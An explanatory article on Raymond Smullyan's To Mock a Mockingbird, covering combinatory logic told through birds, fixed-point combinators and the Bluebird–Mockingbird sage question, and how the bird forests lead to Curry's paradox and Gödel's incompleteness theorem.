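# Smullyan's To Mock a Mockingbird: combinatory logic and fixed points told as a forest of birds

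## What is the book, and how can birds stand for functions?

*To Mock a Mockingbird and Other Logic Puzzles* (1985) is a puzzle book by the American logician Raymond Smullyan (1919–2017). Most of it teaches combinatory logic, a calculus of functions without variables, through stories about a forest where each bird answers a bird's name with a bird's name. The puzzles begin with almost no assumptions and end at Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that, roughly, no consistent list of axioms that a machine could write out settles every question of arithmetic.

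Smullyan worked as a stage magician and taught piano before taking a doctorate at Princeton in 1959, at 40. His supervisor was Alonzo Church, whose lambda calculus is the better-known alternative to combinatory logic. The puzzle books came later, "sort of by accident", as Smullyan told Shelley Kronzek in an interview for Dover Publications. Oscar Collier, an editor at Prentice-Hall, had asked his son-in-law Melvin Fitting, a student of Smullyan's, about writing one.

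Knopf published *To Mock a Mockingbird and Other Logic Puzzles* in June 1985. The Raymond Smullyan Society announced a corrected US edition, with a foreword by Fitting, under its new imprint, What Is the Name of This Press. The Society's page for the book lists the publication date as October 28, 2025.

The book has 25 chapters in six parts. The first eight chapters contain ordinary logic puzzles, many about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and no birds of this kind. The 1985 Kirkus Reviews notice, *To Mock a Mockingbird And Other Logic Puzzles*, describes a puzzle about three brothers who look alike. John and James always lie, William never does, and the reader must find a three-word question that shows whether a given brother is John. "Are you James?" works because only John answers yes. Inspector Craig of Scotland Yard, a regular in Smullyan's books, also appears in these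 chapters, searching for the Fountain of Youth.

Craig then spends a summer going from forest to forest. The table of contents at the bookseller Ex Libris lists five chapters of basic bird puzzles, then four forests where it also matters which birds sing (Curry's, Russell's, one without a name, and Gödel's), then the Master Forest and a last part called "The Grand Question".

### Functions without variables

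A schoolbook definition of a function needs a placeholder. In f(x) = x², the letter x only marks where the input goes, so f(y) = y² defines the same function. Logicians call such placeholders bound variables, and they can cause errors when someone substitutes one expression for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combinatory Logic* gives the example "Everybody reads him and Russell", which in symbols is "for every x, x reads y and x reads Russell", with y for "him". Replacing y with x changes the meaning to "Everybody reads himself and Russell". A system with bound variables needs extra rules to prevent such errors.

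The logician Moses Schönfinkel found a way to write formulas without placeholders, which he presented in a lecture at Göttingen in 1920. He replaced the placeholders with a few fixed operators that copy, drop and rearrange their inputs, repeated as often as the formula requires.

Haskell Curry, an American, had the same idea independently a few years later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)*, he noticed while reading the first chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* that substitution was much more complicated than the other rule of inference. In 1926–27 he tried to break it down into its simplest steps and arrived at operators he called combinators. The following year he came across Schönfinkel's paper in the library at Princeton and ran, shocked, to the office of the geometer Oswald Veblen. Veblen calmed him down by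 saying that he was always glad when somebody else had one of his ideas, because it showed that he was on the right track. Curry made the subject his life's work and named it combinatory logic.

*To Dissect a Mockingbird* (Keenan, 1996) explains that Smullyan chose birds in memory of Haskell Curry, a lifelong bird-watcher. Mathematicians now use Smullyan's bird names in research papers. For example, *The combinator M and the Mockingbird lattice* (2022) studies the system whose only combinator is the Mockingbird.

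### The rule of the forest

When you call the name of bird y to bird x, x answers with the name of a bird, which may be x, y or another bird. Smullyan writes xy for the bird that x names. So x is a function, y is its input and xy is its output.

People who already know about functions can find the bird analogy harder than people who don't. In a thread titled *To Mock A Mockingbird* on a mailing list for the programming language Haskell, a reader named Patrick guessed that a bird must be a function from text to text, since it hears a call and makes a call. He then could not see how one bird could know what another would answer. The reply was that a bird takes a bird and returns a bird, and there is no other kind of data. The names are only a way of passing one bird to another, and all that matters about a bird is how it responds.

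A bird hears one name at a time, so a function of two inputs has to work in two stages. For example, if you give subtraction the input 3, it returns a new function, "3 minus whatever comes next". If you then give that function y, it returns 3 − y. Programmers call this currying, though Curry protested at the name because he got the idea from Schönfinkel. In the forest, xyz means (xy)z, so you call y to x and then call z to the bird that x named.

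Order matters, and so do brackets. The programmer Eric Lippert, in *The names of birds, part 1*, describes a forest with just two birds, A and M, small enough to write down whole:

AA = M, AM = A, MA = M, MM = M.

Here AM and MA are different birds. Moving the brackets can also change the result, since (AA)A = MA = M, while A(AA) = AM = A. The same thing happens with everyday functions, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Differentiating x² + 4x − 6 and then substituting 8 for x gives 20, but substituting 8 first gives the constant 90, whose derivative is 0.

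These are the birds that matter most for what follows.

| Bird | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity bird I | Ix = x | answers whatever it hears |
| Kestrel K | Kxy = x | keeps the first input, drops the second |
| Mockingbird M | Mx = xx | answers as x would on hearing its own name |
| Starling S | Sxyz = xz(yz) | gives z to both x and y, then applies one result to the other |
| Bluebird B | Bxyz = x(yz) | composes two birds |
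| Cardinal C | Cxyz = xzy | swaps two inputs |
| Lark L | Lxy = x(yy) | applies x to y's answer to itself |
| Sage bird Θ | Θx = x(Θx) | finds a bird that x is fond of |

Smullyan calls a bird x "fond" of a bird y when xy = y, which means that y is a fixed point of x.

The Cardinal illustrates how Schönfinkel and Curry aimed to eliminate variables. The law x + y = y + x states a property of addition, though it mentions x and y. If we write the sum as +xy, with the function first, the Cardinal's rule gives C+xy = +yx. The law can then be written without variables as C+ = +, if functions that always give the same results count as equal.

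### Three small proofs

Suppose a forest contains a Starling and a Kestrel. Call K to S, call K again to the bird that S names, and then call any bird x to the result. By the Starling's rule, with K in the first two places,

SKKx = Kx(Kx).

The right-hand side is a Kestrel that has heard x and then Kx. It keeps x and drops Kx, so SKKx = x and SKK is an identity bird.

Any bird y can replace the second K in SKK without changing the output, because SKyx = Kx(yx) = x. So SK(KK) also answers x to x. But the rules for S and K do not prove that SKK and SK(KK) are the same bird. Two birds can agree on every input and still be distinct, much as two programs can compute the same thing in different ways.

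With I in hand, the Mockingbird is one step away:

SIIx = Ix(Ix) = xx.

In the expression xx, a function takes itself as input. Set theory treats a function as a set of input–output pairs, and under that definition it makes little sense for a function to be one of its own inputs. Calling a bird's own name to it seems natural, though, which I suspect is much of the value of the metaphor. In 1969 the logician Dana Scott addressed the difficulty by building set-theoretic models of the lambda calculus, in which functions can take themselves as inputs.

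The third proof answers a riddle from the book, quoted in the programmer's notes *A Riddle*: why must an egocentric Kestrel be "extremely lonely"? An egocentric bird is fond of itself, which for the Kestrel means KK = K. For any bird x, the Kestrel's rule gives KKx = K. Since KK = K, KKx also equals Kx, so Kx = K. The Kestrel therefore gives its own name whatever bird's name it hears. For any second bird y, the rule gives Kxy = x, but Kx = K also gives Kxy = Ky = K. So x = K, and since x could be any bird, the Kestrel is the only bird in the forest.

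A forest with a Kestrel has either one bird or infinitely many. If Kx = Ky, then calling any bird z to both sides gives x = y, so K gives different answers to different birds. In a finite forest, K's answers must then include every bird, even K itself, so K = Ka for some bird a. But Ka answers a to every bird, so K does too. Since K also gives different birds different answers, the forest can have only one bird. Lippert's two-bird forest therefore has no Kestrel, and the forests worth studying are infinite.

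### Why S and K are enough

The Starling (S) and the Kestrel (K) can produce many birds besides I and M. For any rule that only applies its inputs to one another, in any order and with any repeats or omissions, some combination of S and K obeys it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property combinatorial completeness. It holds because there is a recipe for removing the variables from such a rule one at a time.

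Say the wanted bird should answer E on hearing x, where E is some expression.

- If E is just x, use I, which is SKK.
- If x does not occur in E, use KE, because KEx = E.
- Otherwise E has the form PQ, with P and Q both shorter than E. Find a bird P′ with P′x = P and a bird Q′ with Q′x = Q, and use SP′Q′. The Starling's rule gives SP′Q′x = P′x(Q′x) = PQ.

The pieces get shorter each time, so the process stops. For a rule with several inputs, remove the last variable first and work backwards. Applied to xx, the recipe produces SII, the Mockingbird found above. The Bluebird comes out, after some tidying, as S(KS)K, and checking it takes two lines:

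S(KS)Kx = KSx(Kx) = S(Kx)

S(Kx)yz = Kxz(yz) = x(yz).

Schönfinkel already knew that these two combinators were enough, and had essentially this procedure. S and K can do much more than rearrange inputs, because expressions built from them can also encode numbers and truth values. Lippert writes in *The names of birds, part 4* that if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute something, some expression in S and K can too.

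### Where readers get stuck

In his preface, which Keenan quotes, Smullyan promised that the subject is "no more difficult to learn than high school algebra or geometry". The reviewer at Kirkus Reviews doubted this, warning that "novices may soon be over their heads" in graduate-course material once the mockingbirds arrive, about halfway through, and that armchair amateurs might prefer to stay in the first half. *Raymond Smullyan, 1919–2017* (Ken, 2017), an obituary by two computer scientists, credits Smullyan with making such a subject readable to non-experts.

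In *To Mock a Mockingbird*, Stolarek (2013) describes taking a year and three attempts to get through Smullyan's book of the same name. He stopped twice in part three because he could not solve the first ten bird puzzles, and although he could more or less follow the solutions, reading on felt like cheating. He had also tried to replace the birds with formal notation, including quantifiers, which he came to think was a major mistake. On the third attempt he let himself read the solutions, and after a while he was solving most of the puzzles on his own.

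His experience partly reconciles Smullyan with the reviewer. Checking that SKKx = x does need only school algebra, since it takes two substitutions. Finding SKK in the first place, which the reader must do to solve a puzzle, is harder. The recipe for S and K would make much of the search routine, but Smullyan leaves computing with those birds until part five, so a reader in part three has to search without it.

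Some solutions depend on facts from a hundred pages earlier, and Stolarek advises keeping a notebook of every result and a separate pad for scratch work.

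## When must every bird have a fixed point, and can one bird find them all?

The bird puzzles begin in chapter 9 with a forest that contains a Mockingbird and, for any birds A and B, a bird C that composes them, meaning that Cx = A(Bx) for every x. (C is a label here, not the Cardinal.) The reader has to prove from these two facts that every bird is fond of at least one bird.

### The first theorem

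Take any bird A, and let C be the composition of A with the Mockingbird, so that Cx = A(Mx) for every x. Then call C's own name to it:

CC = A(MC) = A(CC).

The last step holds because MC = CC. So when A hears CC it answers CC, which means that A is fond of CC.

The proof is easy to check, but it can look like a trick. In *The names of birds, part 2*, Lippert (2023) makes it more intuitive by supposing that A has no fixed point. Then A always answers with a different bird from the one it hears. Since Cx = A(xx), C's answer to x is never xx, x's own answer to x. So C differs from every bird in the forest on at least one input and cannot live there, but the composition condition guarantees that it does. Georg Cantor used the same kind of argument in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A year before the bird book came out, Smullyan (1984), in *Fixed points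 and self-reference*, derived both Gödel's diagonal argument and a generalization of the recursion theorem from one abstract fixed-point theorem.

The composition condition is essential. In the two-bird forest of the previous section (AA = M, AM = A, MA = M, MM = M), M is a Mockingbird, but A is fond of neither bird. A bird that composes A with M would have to answer A to every bird, and neither bird does that.

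The automated theorem prover OTTER proved the theorem in 0.29 seconds, according to files at the software repository Netlib (1988). OTTER assumed that some bird A had no fixed point and reached a contradiction in three steps, using the same composition of A with M. Members of the Lean community (2020) later wrote out the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

If A is the Mockingbird M, there is a bird E with ME = E. But ME = EE by the definition of M, so EE = E and the forest has an egocentric bird.

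If A is the Kestrel, there is a bird y with Ky = y. For any bird x,

yx = Kyx = y,

so y answers its own name to everything. The egocentric Kestrel of the previous section did this too, but it had to live alone. Here y need not be the Kestrel, and the forest can be infinite.

The theorem also covers pairs of birds. Given any A and B, the bird that composes B with A has a fixed point x, so B(Ax) = x. If y = Ax, then By = x, so each bird's answer is the other's input. Smullyan calls two such birds compatible.

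### Agreeable birds

The only fact the proof uses about the Mockingbird is that it gives the same answer as C on some input. Smullyan calls a bird D agreeable if for every bird B there is at least one x with Dx = Bx. The Mockingbird is agreeable because it gives the same answer as B when the input is B itself.

Any agreeable bird D can take the Mockingbird's place. Let Cx = A(Dx). Since D is agreeable, it gives the same answer as C on some bird y, so

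Dy = Cy = A(Dy),

and A is fond of Dy.

In a forest with compositions and an identity bird I, every bird has a fixed point if and only if some bird is agreeable. The agreeable bird is necessary because if every bird B has a fixed point x, then Bx = x = Ix. So I gives the same answer as B on x, which makes I agreeable.

### Sage birds

In the first theorem, C depends on A, so each bird needs its own construction. A sage bird Θ would remove that need, because Θx would be a fixed point of x for every bird x. Chapman University's *COL axioms*, a list of test problems for theorem provers, uses "weak fixed point property" to mean that each bird has a fixed point and "strong fixed point property" to mean that a single bird supplies them all.

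The Lark, with its rule Lxy = x(yy), takes us most of the way. Since yy = My, the bird Lx is the composition of x with the Mockingbird, which is the C of the first theorem. The fixed point CC becomes Lx(Lx), and the Lark's rule confirms it:

Lx(Lx) = x(Lx(Lx)).

So a forest with a Lark has the weak property, even if it has no Mockingbird and not all birds have compositions. For a sage, we need one bird that turns x into Lx(Lx). Here are two:

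BMLx = M(Lx) = Lx(Lx)

SLLx = Lx(Lx).

Another of Smullyan's birds, the Owl, gives a shortcut. Its rule is Oxy = y(xy). If the Owl is fond of a bird Θ, so that OΘ = Θ, then Θx = OΘx = x(Θx) for every bird x. This makes Θx a fixed point of x, so Θ is a sage.

The logician Corrado Böhm observed that in the lambda calculus, the sages are exactly the birds that the Owl is fond of. If Θ is a sage, then ΘO is a fixed point of O, so ΘO is a sage too. In *Discriminating Lambda-Terms Using Clocked Böhm Trees* (2014), Endrullis, Hendriks and colleagues prove that starting with Curry's sage Y and repeatedly adding Owls (Y, YO, YOO and so on) never gives the same sage twice. Whether this holds for every starting sage was still an open problem.

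Curry's sage is the Y combinator, usually written in lambda notation:

Y = λf.(λs.f(ss))(λs.f(ss)).

Here "λs." means "the function that takes s to what follows". Each part has a counterpart in the forest.

| Part of Y | Bird | Why |
|---|---|---|
| λs.f(ss) | Lf | Lfs = f(ss) |
| (λs.f(ss))(λs.f(ss)) | Lf(Lf) | the same bird hears its own name |
| the whole, with λf in front | SLL or BML | both turn f into Lf(Lf) |

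### How a sage gives recursion

A recursive function is one whose definition uses the function itself. For example, we usually define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1. With a sage, you can define the factorial without this self-reference.

Let F be a function that takes any function g and returns a new one: "for 0 give 1, and for any other n give n × g(n − 1)". F does not refer to itself. But if F is fond of g, then g(n) = n × g(n − 1) and g(0) = 1, so g is the factorial. The sage supplies this g as ΘF:

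ΘF3 = F(ΘF)3 = 3 × ΘF2 = 3 × 2 × ΘF1 = 3 × 2 × 1 × ΘF0 = 6.

When the input reaches 0, F ignores g and the calculation stops.

raganwald (2018), in *mockingbirds sage birds and widowbirds*, builds such functions in JavaScript. The essay points out that once a function no longer refers to itself, programmers can combine it with other functions more flexibly.

However, a direct translation of Y into JavaScript never stops. JavaScript works out an input completely before passing it on. To work out F(ΘF), it first needs the value of ΘF, which is F(ΘF), which again needs ΘF. The program repeats this step forever and never reaches the 3. Languages such as Haskell avoid this by working out an input only when they need it. In JavaScript, the usual remedy is to replace ss in Y with λv.ssv, a function that behaves like ss but does nothing until it receives an input v.

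### Can Bluebirds and Mockingbirds make a sage?

Smullyan asked in the book whether B and M are enough to build a sage. They do give each bird x a fixed point:

M(BxM) = BxM(BxM) = x(M(BxM)).

This is the first theorem again, with BxM as C. The difficulty is to find one bird, made only of Bs and Ms, that does this for every x. In M(BxM) the x stands in the middle, but when you call x to a bird, x comes last. The Cardinal can move it, because CBMx = BxM. So with a Cardinal there is a sage:

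BM(CBM)x = M(CBMx) = M(BxM).

B and M cannot move x in this way. Their rules, Bxyz = x(yz) and Mx = xx, never change the last letter of an expression. If Y is made of Bs and Ms, then Yx ends in x, and so does everything the rules can turn it into. M(BxM) ends in M, so Yx can never equal it. But x might have other fixed points that end in x, so this does not settle the question.

In *Problem # 4* (Statman, 2006), an entry in a list of open problems about the lambda calculus, the logician Richard Statman notes that researchers had already ruled out building a stricter kind of sage from B and M. A sage Y of this kind must turn Yx into x(Yx) using the rules only from left to right, which logicians call reducing. Alan Turing's sage, UU, where Uxy = y(xxy), does this because UUx becomes x(UUx) in one step. The sage SLL does not, because SLLx never reduces to x(SLLx). The two are still equal, since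 SLLx reduces to Lx(Lx) and then to x(Lx(Lx)), and x(SLLx) also reduces to x(Lx(Lx)). McCune and Wos (1991), in *The absence and the presence of fixed point combinators*, and Statman, in 1993, showed that no combination of B and M is a sage of Turing's kind, but one like SLL remained possible.

In a 2011 manuscript, Statman proposed a proof for the full question. He first showed, correctly, that any sage made of B and M would be equivalent to an expression of a special form called a polynomial. He then argued that reducing a polynomial applied to x always ends, which would exclude sages, since Yx = x(Yx) = x(x(Yx)) and so on without end. But the second part was wrong, as a counterexample below shows. The question was still open when the Mathematical Association of America reviewed a 2017 volume of essays on Smullyan's work.

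### Imamura's proof

In September 2026 Takuma Imamura, an independent researcher in Kyoto, proved that B and M cannot make a sage, even together with the Identity bird (*Bluebirds and Mockingbirds Cannot Produce a Fixed-Point Combinator*, 2026).

The proof finds a quantity that is the same for any two equal expressions, and then shows that it differs between Yx and x(Yx). To calculate it, reduce the expression in a fixed order, always working on the leftmost part that a rule applies to and whose own parts cannot be reduced further. Each time the Mockingbird rule turns MA into AA, write down two numbers:

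- p, the number of x's to the left of MA
- q, the number of x's in A, the part that the Mockingbird copies.

Each Bluebird step removes a B and makes the expression shorter. So if the reduction never ends, it includes infinitely many Mockingbird steps, which give an infinite list of pairs (p, q). Imamura proves that if two expressions are equal, their lists become identical after you delete a finite number of pairs from the start of each.

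Now compare Yx with x(Yx). The extra x in front adds 1 to every p and leaves every q unchanged. If q keeps rising, each value of q occurs at most once in a list. A pair in one list can then match only the pair with the same q in the other, but their p's differ by 1. So no pair appears in both lists, and Yx and x(Yx) are not equal.

It remains to show that q keeps rising. Suppose Y reduces to a bird P that cannot be reduced further, while the reduction of Px never ends. (The other cases are easy. If reducing Yx ends in some N, then x(Yx) ends in xN, which has one more x. If reducing Y itself never ends, every pair is (0, 0) for Yx and (1, 0) for x(Yx).)

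Px ends in x, and since P cannot be reduced, the next rule must act on a part that includes this last x. Imamura shows that this holds at every later stage. So whenever the Mockingbird copies A, the copied A ends in x and is at the end of the whole expression.

After the copying, the expression ends in AA. Until the next Mockingbird step, the Bluebird can only break up what stands to the left of the second A, which gives an expression of the form

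U₁(U₂(…(UₖA)…)).

Here Uₖ is what remains of the end of the first A, so it ends in x. The next Mockingbird to act is one of the U's. It cannot be Uₖ, which ends in x, not M, so it is further left. It therefore copies everything after it, including Uₖ and all of the old A. The new copied part has at least one more x than the old one, so q has increased.

This argument does not apply to the fixed point M(BxM), because that expression ends in M. The Mockingbird copies BxM every time, so q is always 1 and the pairs are (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on. Adding 1 to each p gives the same list without its first pair, as expected, because M(BxM) equals x(M(BxM)).

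### A near miss

The counterexample to Statman's 2011 argument is the bird T = BM(B(BM)B), which comes remarkably close to being a sage. Let A₀ = BM(Bx), A₁ = BxA₀, A₂ = BxA₁ and so on, so that each one has one more x than the last. The reduction of Tx begins

Tx = M(B(BM)Bx) = M(BM(Bx)) = MA₀.

The Mockingbird then copies A₀:

MA₀ = A₀A₀ = BM(Bx)A₀ = M(BxA₀) = MA₁.

The next round also brings an x to the front:

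MA₁ = A₁A₁ = BxA₀A₁ = x(A₀A₁) = x(MA₂).

The round after that adds two more x's in front, the next adds three, and so on.

| Expression before the Mockingbird step | p | q | p for x(Tx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MA₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x(MA₂) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x(x(x(MA₃))) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| six x's, then MA₄ | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Tx produces as many x's as you like, just as a sage would, but what is left over keeps growing and never equals Tx again. For q = 3, the only pair for Tx is (1, 3) and the only pair for x(Tx) is (2, 3). The same mismatch occurs at every other value of q.

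This hardly matters for programming. Goldberg (2005) notes in *On the Recursive Enumerability of Fixed-Point Combinators* that such expressions can define recursive functions just as well as real sages can.

A small change to the rules would also have changed the answer. The Warbler, with the rule Wxy = xyy, copies an input as the Mockingbird does, and B and W alone can make a sage: B(WW)(BW(BBB)). Imamura uses an example with B, W and I to show that the proof fails for the Warbler because the Warbler can copy the same part repeatedly, so q need not rise.

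One version of Smullyan's question is still open. Nobody knows whether some combination Y of B, M and I satisfies Yx = x(Yx) under the lambda calculus's broader definitions of equality. For example, BIIx = I(Ix) = x, so BII gives the same answers as I, but the birds' rules alone never turn BII into I. They are different in Imamura's proof but equal in the lambda calculus, both under β-equality, which allows simplification inside a function, and under βη-equality, which also counts functions as equal if they give the same answer to every input. These extra equalities make Yx = x(Yx) easier to satisfy.

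Smullyan's birds have prompted other research too. *The combinator M and the Mockingbird lattice* shows that the expressions made only of Ms form lattices when ordered by reduction. A lattice is an ordering in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Vatan (2022), in *On Universality of the S Combinator*, proves that Starlings alone cannot make a Kestrel. Several puzzles from the book have also become standard test problems for theorem provers. One is to prove that any forest with a Lark has an egocentric bird.

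## How does the forest arrive at Curry's paradox and Gödel's theorem?

In part four of the book, birds also sing. A singing bird stands for a true statement and a silent bird for a false one, so the forest now has a logic as well as functions. Stolarek had trouble again at this point.

Each of these forests illustrates a standard argument in logic. A simplified forest with only one or two laws is enough to make the argument, though Smullyan's own versions differ in detail.

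### Curry's forest

Curry's forest has a bird P that plays the part of "if … then". It obeys two laws.

1. Pxy sings exactly when x is silent or y sings.
2. For every bird x, there is a bird y that sings exactly when Pyx sings.

The first law is the usual rule for "if x, then y", which logicians count as false only when x is true and y is false. Together, the two laws imply that every bird in the forest sings, even though the second looks harmless.

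To prove this, take any bird x, and let y be the bird that the second law provides.

- Suppose y is silent. Then Pyx sings, by the first law. But then y sings too, by the second law. So y cannot be silent.
- Since y sings, Pyx sings, by the second law.
- By the first law, Pyx sings only if y is silent or x sings. Since y is not silent, x sings.

In English, y is the sentence "If this sentence is true, then x." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) uses "time is infinite" for x. Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, time is infinite, and since we supposed it is true, time is infinite. So if the sentence is true, time is infinite. That is what the sentence says, so it is true, and therefore time is infinite. The same argument "proves" that all numbers are prime.

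The English version never uses the word "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it needs only a sentence interchangeable with "if this sentence is true, then x" and two principles about "if". Modus ponens lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Contraction lets us conclude "if A, then B" without assuming A, provided that it follows from A. The argument uses the assumption that the sentence is true twice, first to get "if this sentence is true, then x" and then to infer x from it. Contraction lets the two uses count as one.

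Some logicians try to escape the paradox by restricting contraction. Among the birds, contraction corresponds to the Warbler (W), which copies an input. Roberts (2021) notes in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that the birds B, C and I correspond to linear logic, which lacks contraction, and that adding W gives relevance logic. B, C and I cannot make a sage. Their rules never change the number of x's in an expression, but a sage Y must satisfy Yx = x(Yx), which has one more x on the right than on the left.

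### Where the second law comes from

Fixed points supply the second law. The Cardinal swaps P's inputs, so CPxy = Pyx. If y is a fixed point of CPx, then

y = CPxy = Pyx.

If C is a Cardinal and L is a Lark, the bird y = L(CPx)(L(CPx)) is the same bird as Pyx, so one sings exactly when the other does. Therefore, if a forest has a Cardinal, a Lark and a bird P that obeys the first law, all its birds sing.

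Curry's own presentation, in 1942, was close to this. One of his two versions uses a property h, which a thing has exactly when "it has itself" implies that time is infinite. Write t for "time is infinite" and hx for "x has property h". Then hx = P(xx)t, so

hh = P(hh)t.

The bird h is L(CPt), the Lark's half of the fixed point above.

The problem had already arisen in Curry's combinatory logic of 1930 and Church's original lambda calculus of 1932–33. Both were intended as systems of logic in which the same expressions could serve as functions and statements. In 1935 Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser, both former students of Church, showed that the two systems were inconsistent. Each system could list the number functions that it could define and prove to give an answer for every input. Kleene and Rosser used this list to recreate Richard's paradox, which concerns a number defined to differ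 from every definable number.

Curry worked out which features of the systems had made this possible, and found that fixed points and an "if" with the usual rules were enough. Church and Rosser proved in 1936 that the part of Church's system that deals only with functions is consistent. Smullyan's forests without singing belong to this consistent part.

### Russell's forest

Russell's forest replaces "if" with "not". Suppose there is a bird N such that Nx sings exactly when x is silent. If N is fond of y, then y = Ny, so y sings exactly when y is silent, which is impossible. So N cannot live in a forest where every bird has a fixed point.

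Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves has the same form. If xx means "x is a member of itself" and R is defined by Rx = N(xx), then RR = N(RR).

Curry's forest can exist as long as every bird sings, while Russell's cannot exist at all. The two are closely related because if Curry's forest had a silent bird z, Pxz would sing exactly when x was silent, so CPz would be the impossible bird N.

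### Gödel's forest

In Gödel's forest, some of the birds are nightingales. All nightingales sing, and there is a bird G that sings exactly when G is not a nightingale.

Suppose G is silent. Then G must be a nightingale, since otherwise it would sing. But all nightingales sing, so G can't be silent. Therefore G sings, which means it is not a nightingale.

The argument becomes Gödel's theorem when "bird" is read as "sentence of arithmetic", "sings" as "is true" and "is a nightingale" as "is provable in a given formal system". The first law becomes the assumption that the system proves only truths. G becomes a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable, and by the same argument it is both true and unprovable. Because the system proves only truths, it cannot prove that G is false either, so it leaves G undecided.

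Smullyan studied languages with a general version of the second law in *Languages in which self reference is possible* (1957), long before the bird book. Such a language has, for any set of expressions it can define, a sentence that is true exactly when that sentence belongs to the set. If the set contains everything that a system cannot prove, the sentence is G. If the set contained every sentence that is not true, the sentence would be true exactly when it is not true, as in Russell's forest. So these languages cannot define that set. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define its own truths. Gödel's sentence avoids the contradiction because a sentence can be true without being provable.

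The assumption that the system proves only truths is stronger than necessary. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, explains that G is unprovable in any consistent system that includes some basic arithmetic. If the system proved G, it could also prove "G is provable" by checking that proof. But G is equivalent to "G is not provable", so the system would be inconsistent.

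To show that the system cannot refute G either, Gödel assumed a stricter kind of consistency, ω-consistency, which Smullyan discusses in a later puzzle book, *Forever Undecided*. An ω-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving of each individual number that it lacks that property. If G is unprovable, the system can prove that 0 does not encode a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on. So an ω-consistent system cannot also prove that some number does, which it would have to do to refute G.

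### What the fable leaves out

Smullyan assumes the bird G exists as a law of Gödel's forest, but a proof in arithmetic has to construct its counterpart. Most of Gödel's proof goes into showing that sentences about numbers can express claims about sentences and proofs.

The first step is to give each sentence a code number. Any scheme will do if a machine can convert sentences to numbers and back. For instance, you could give each symbol a two-digit number and write the numbers one after another. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can have a code too.

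A machine can check, line by line, whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m. Any system with enough basic arithmetic can express every relation between numbers that a machine can check, and can prove the correct answer for each particular pair. The system can therefore express "the sentence with code m is provable" as "there is a number n that codes a proof of the sentence with code m". This is a statement about numbers, but it is true exactly when the sentence has a proof.

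The last step is to make a sentence refer to its own code, which the diagonal lemma makes possible. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property.

To prove the lemma, take a formula F(x) with one open place and let f be its code. Putting f into the open place gives the sentence F(f). Let d be the function that takes f to the code of F(f), for every such formula. A machine can calculate d, so arithmetic can express it.

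Let A be the property in question, and let F(x) be the formula "the sentence with code d(x) has property A". Then F(f) is equivalent to "the sentence with code d(f) has property A". Since d(f) is the code of F(f), F(f) is equivalent to the claim that F(f) itself has property A. When A is "is not provable", F(f) is G.

This proof follows that of the first bird theorem, where Cx = A(xx) led to CC = A(CC). The difference is that a formula is applied to its own code instead of to itself.

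Roberts traces this common pattern to an abstract theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere, which gives conditions that guarantee fixed points. If some function has no fixed point, those conditions must fail, and this is a general diagonal argument. Noson Yanofsky showed that the results of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski are all special cases. Roberts quotes the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, who wrote that the "childish simplicity" of the proof of Gödel's theorem does not make it less significant.

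### Birds that can do arithmetic

In part six, Smullyan begins to build the missing machinery out of birds. The first step is to find birds that can serve as "true" and "false". The Kestrel K can be true and KI can be false, because

Kxy = x and KIxy = Iy = y.

So a truth value is a bird that chooses between two others, with true (K) choosing the first and false (KI) the second. If p is a truth value, then pxy means "if p, then x, otherwise y". For example, p(KI)K is "not p", since it gives KI when p is K, and K when p is KI.

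The numbers use the Vireo, whose rule is Vxyz = zxy. It holds two birds, x and y, until it hears a third, and then calls both of them to it. Zero is the identity bird I, and the number after n is V(KI)n:

0 = I

1 = V(KI)I

2 = V(KI)(V(KI)I).

Apart from zero, each number holds a label, KI, and the number before it. To test whether a number is zero, call K to it:

0K = IK = K, which is true

V(KI)nK = K(KI)n = KI, which is false.

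Calling KI to a number other than zero gives the number before it, since V(KI)n(KI) = KI(KI)n = n.

Smullyan's numbers differ from the Church numerals, the usual numbers of the lambda calculus, in which n is a function that applies another function n times. A Japanese reader found Smullyan's version hard to follow and wrote a program to check it, in a blog post listed in *smullyanに関するkazutanakaのブックマーク*. The program correctly gives 15,625 for 5 to the power of 3 × 2.

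Addition needs recursion. If m is 0, then m + n is n. Otherwise it is the number after (m − 1) + n. To turn this into a bird, let F be the bird with the rule

Fgmn = mKn(V(KI)(g(m(KI))n)).

Here mK tests whether m is zero. If it is, the answer is n. If not, the answer is the number after g(m − 1)n, where g stands for the addition bird that we are trying to build. A sage Θ then supplies ΘF, which does the addition. For example, to work out 1 + n:

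ΘF1n = 1Kn(V(KI)(ΘF0n)) = V(KI)(ΘF0n)

ΘF0n = 0Kn(…) = n.

So 1 + n = V(KI)n, the number after n. We can define multiplication using addition in the same way, and powers using multiplication. For Stolarek, realizing that such expressions are recursive programs was one of the most satisfying moments in the book.

Russell's paradox does not return when the forest gains truth values, because not every bird is true or false. The bird V(KI)K turns p into p(KI)K, so it acts as "not", and it must have a fixed point x. But x can be neither K nor KI, since "not K" is KI and "not KI" is K. An attempt to calculate x goes on forever.

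### The ideal bird

The final chapter is titled "Is There an Ideal Bird?" In its standard form, the question is whether a single bird could decide every equation between expressions made of S and K. According to the Raymond Smullyan Society, Inspector Craig's final revelation on the journey comes from Gödel's theorem.

No bird can decide even equations of the form X = K. Suppose first that a bird E could tell from hearing a bird x whether x is K, so that Ex is K if x = K and KI otherwise. Then the bird that turns x into "not Ex" gives KI if x is K, and K if x is any other bird, so its answer is never x. But every bird has a fixed point in a forest with S and K, so E does not exist.

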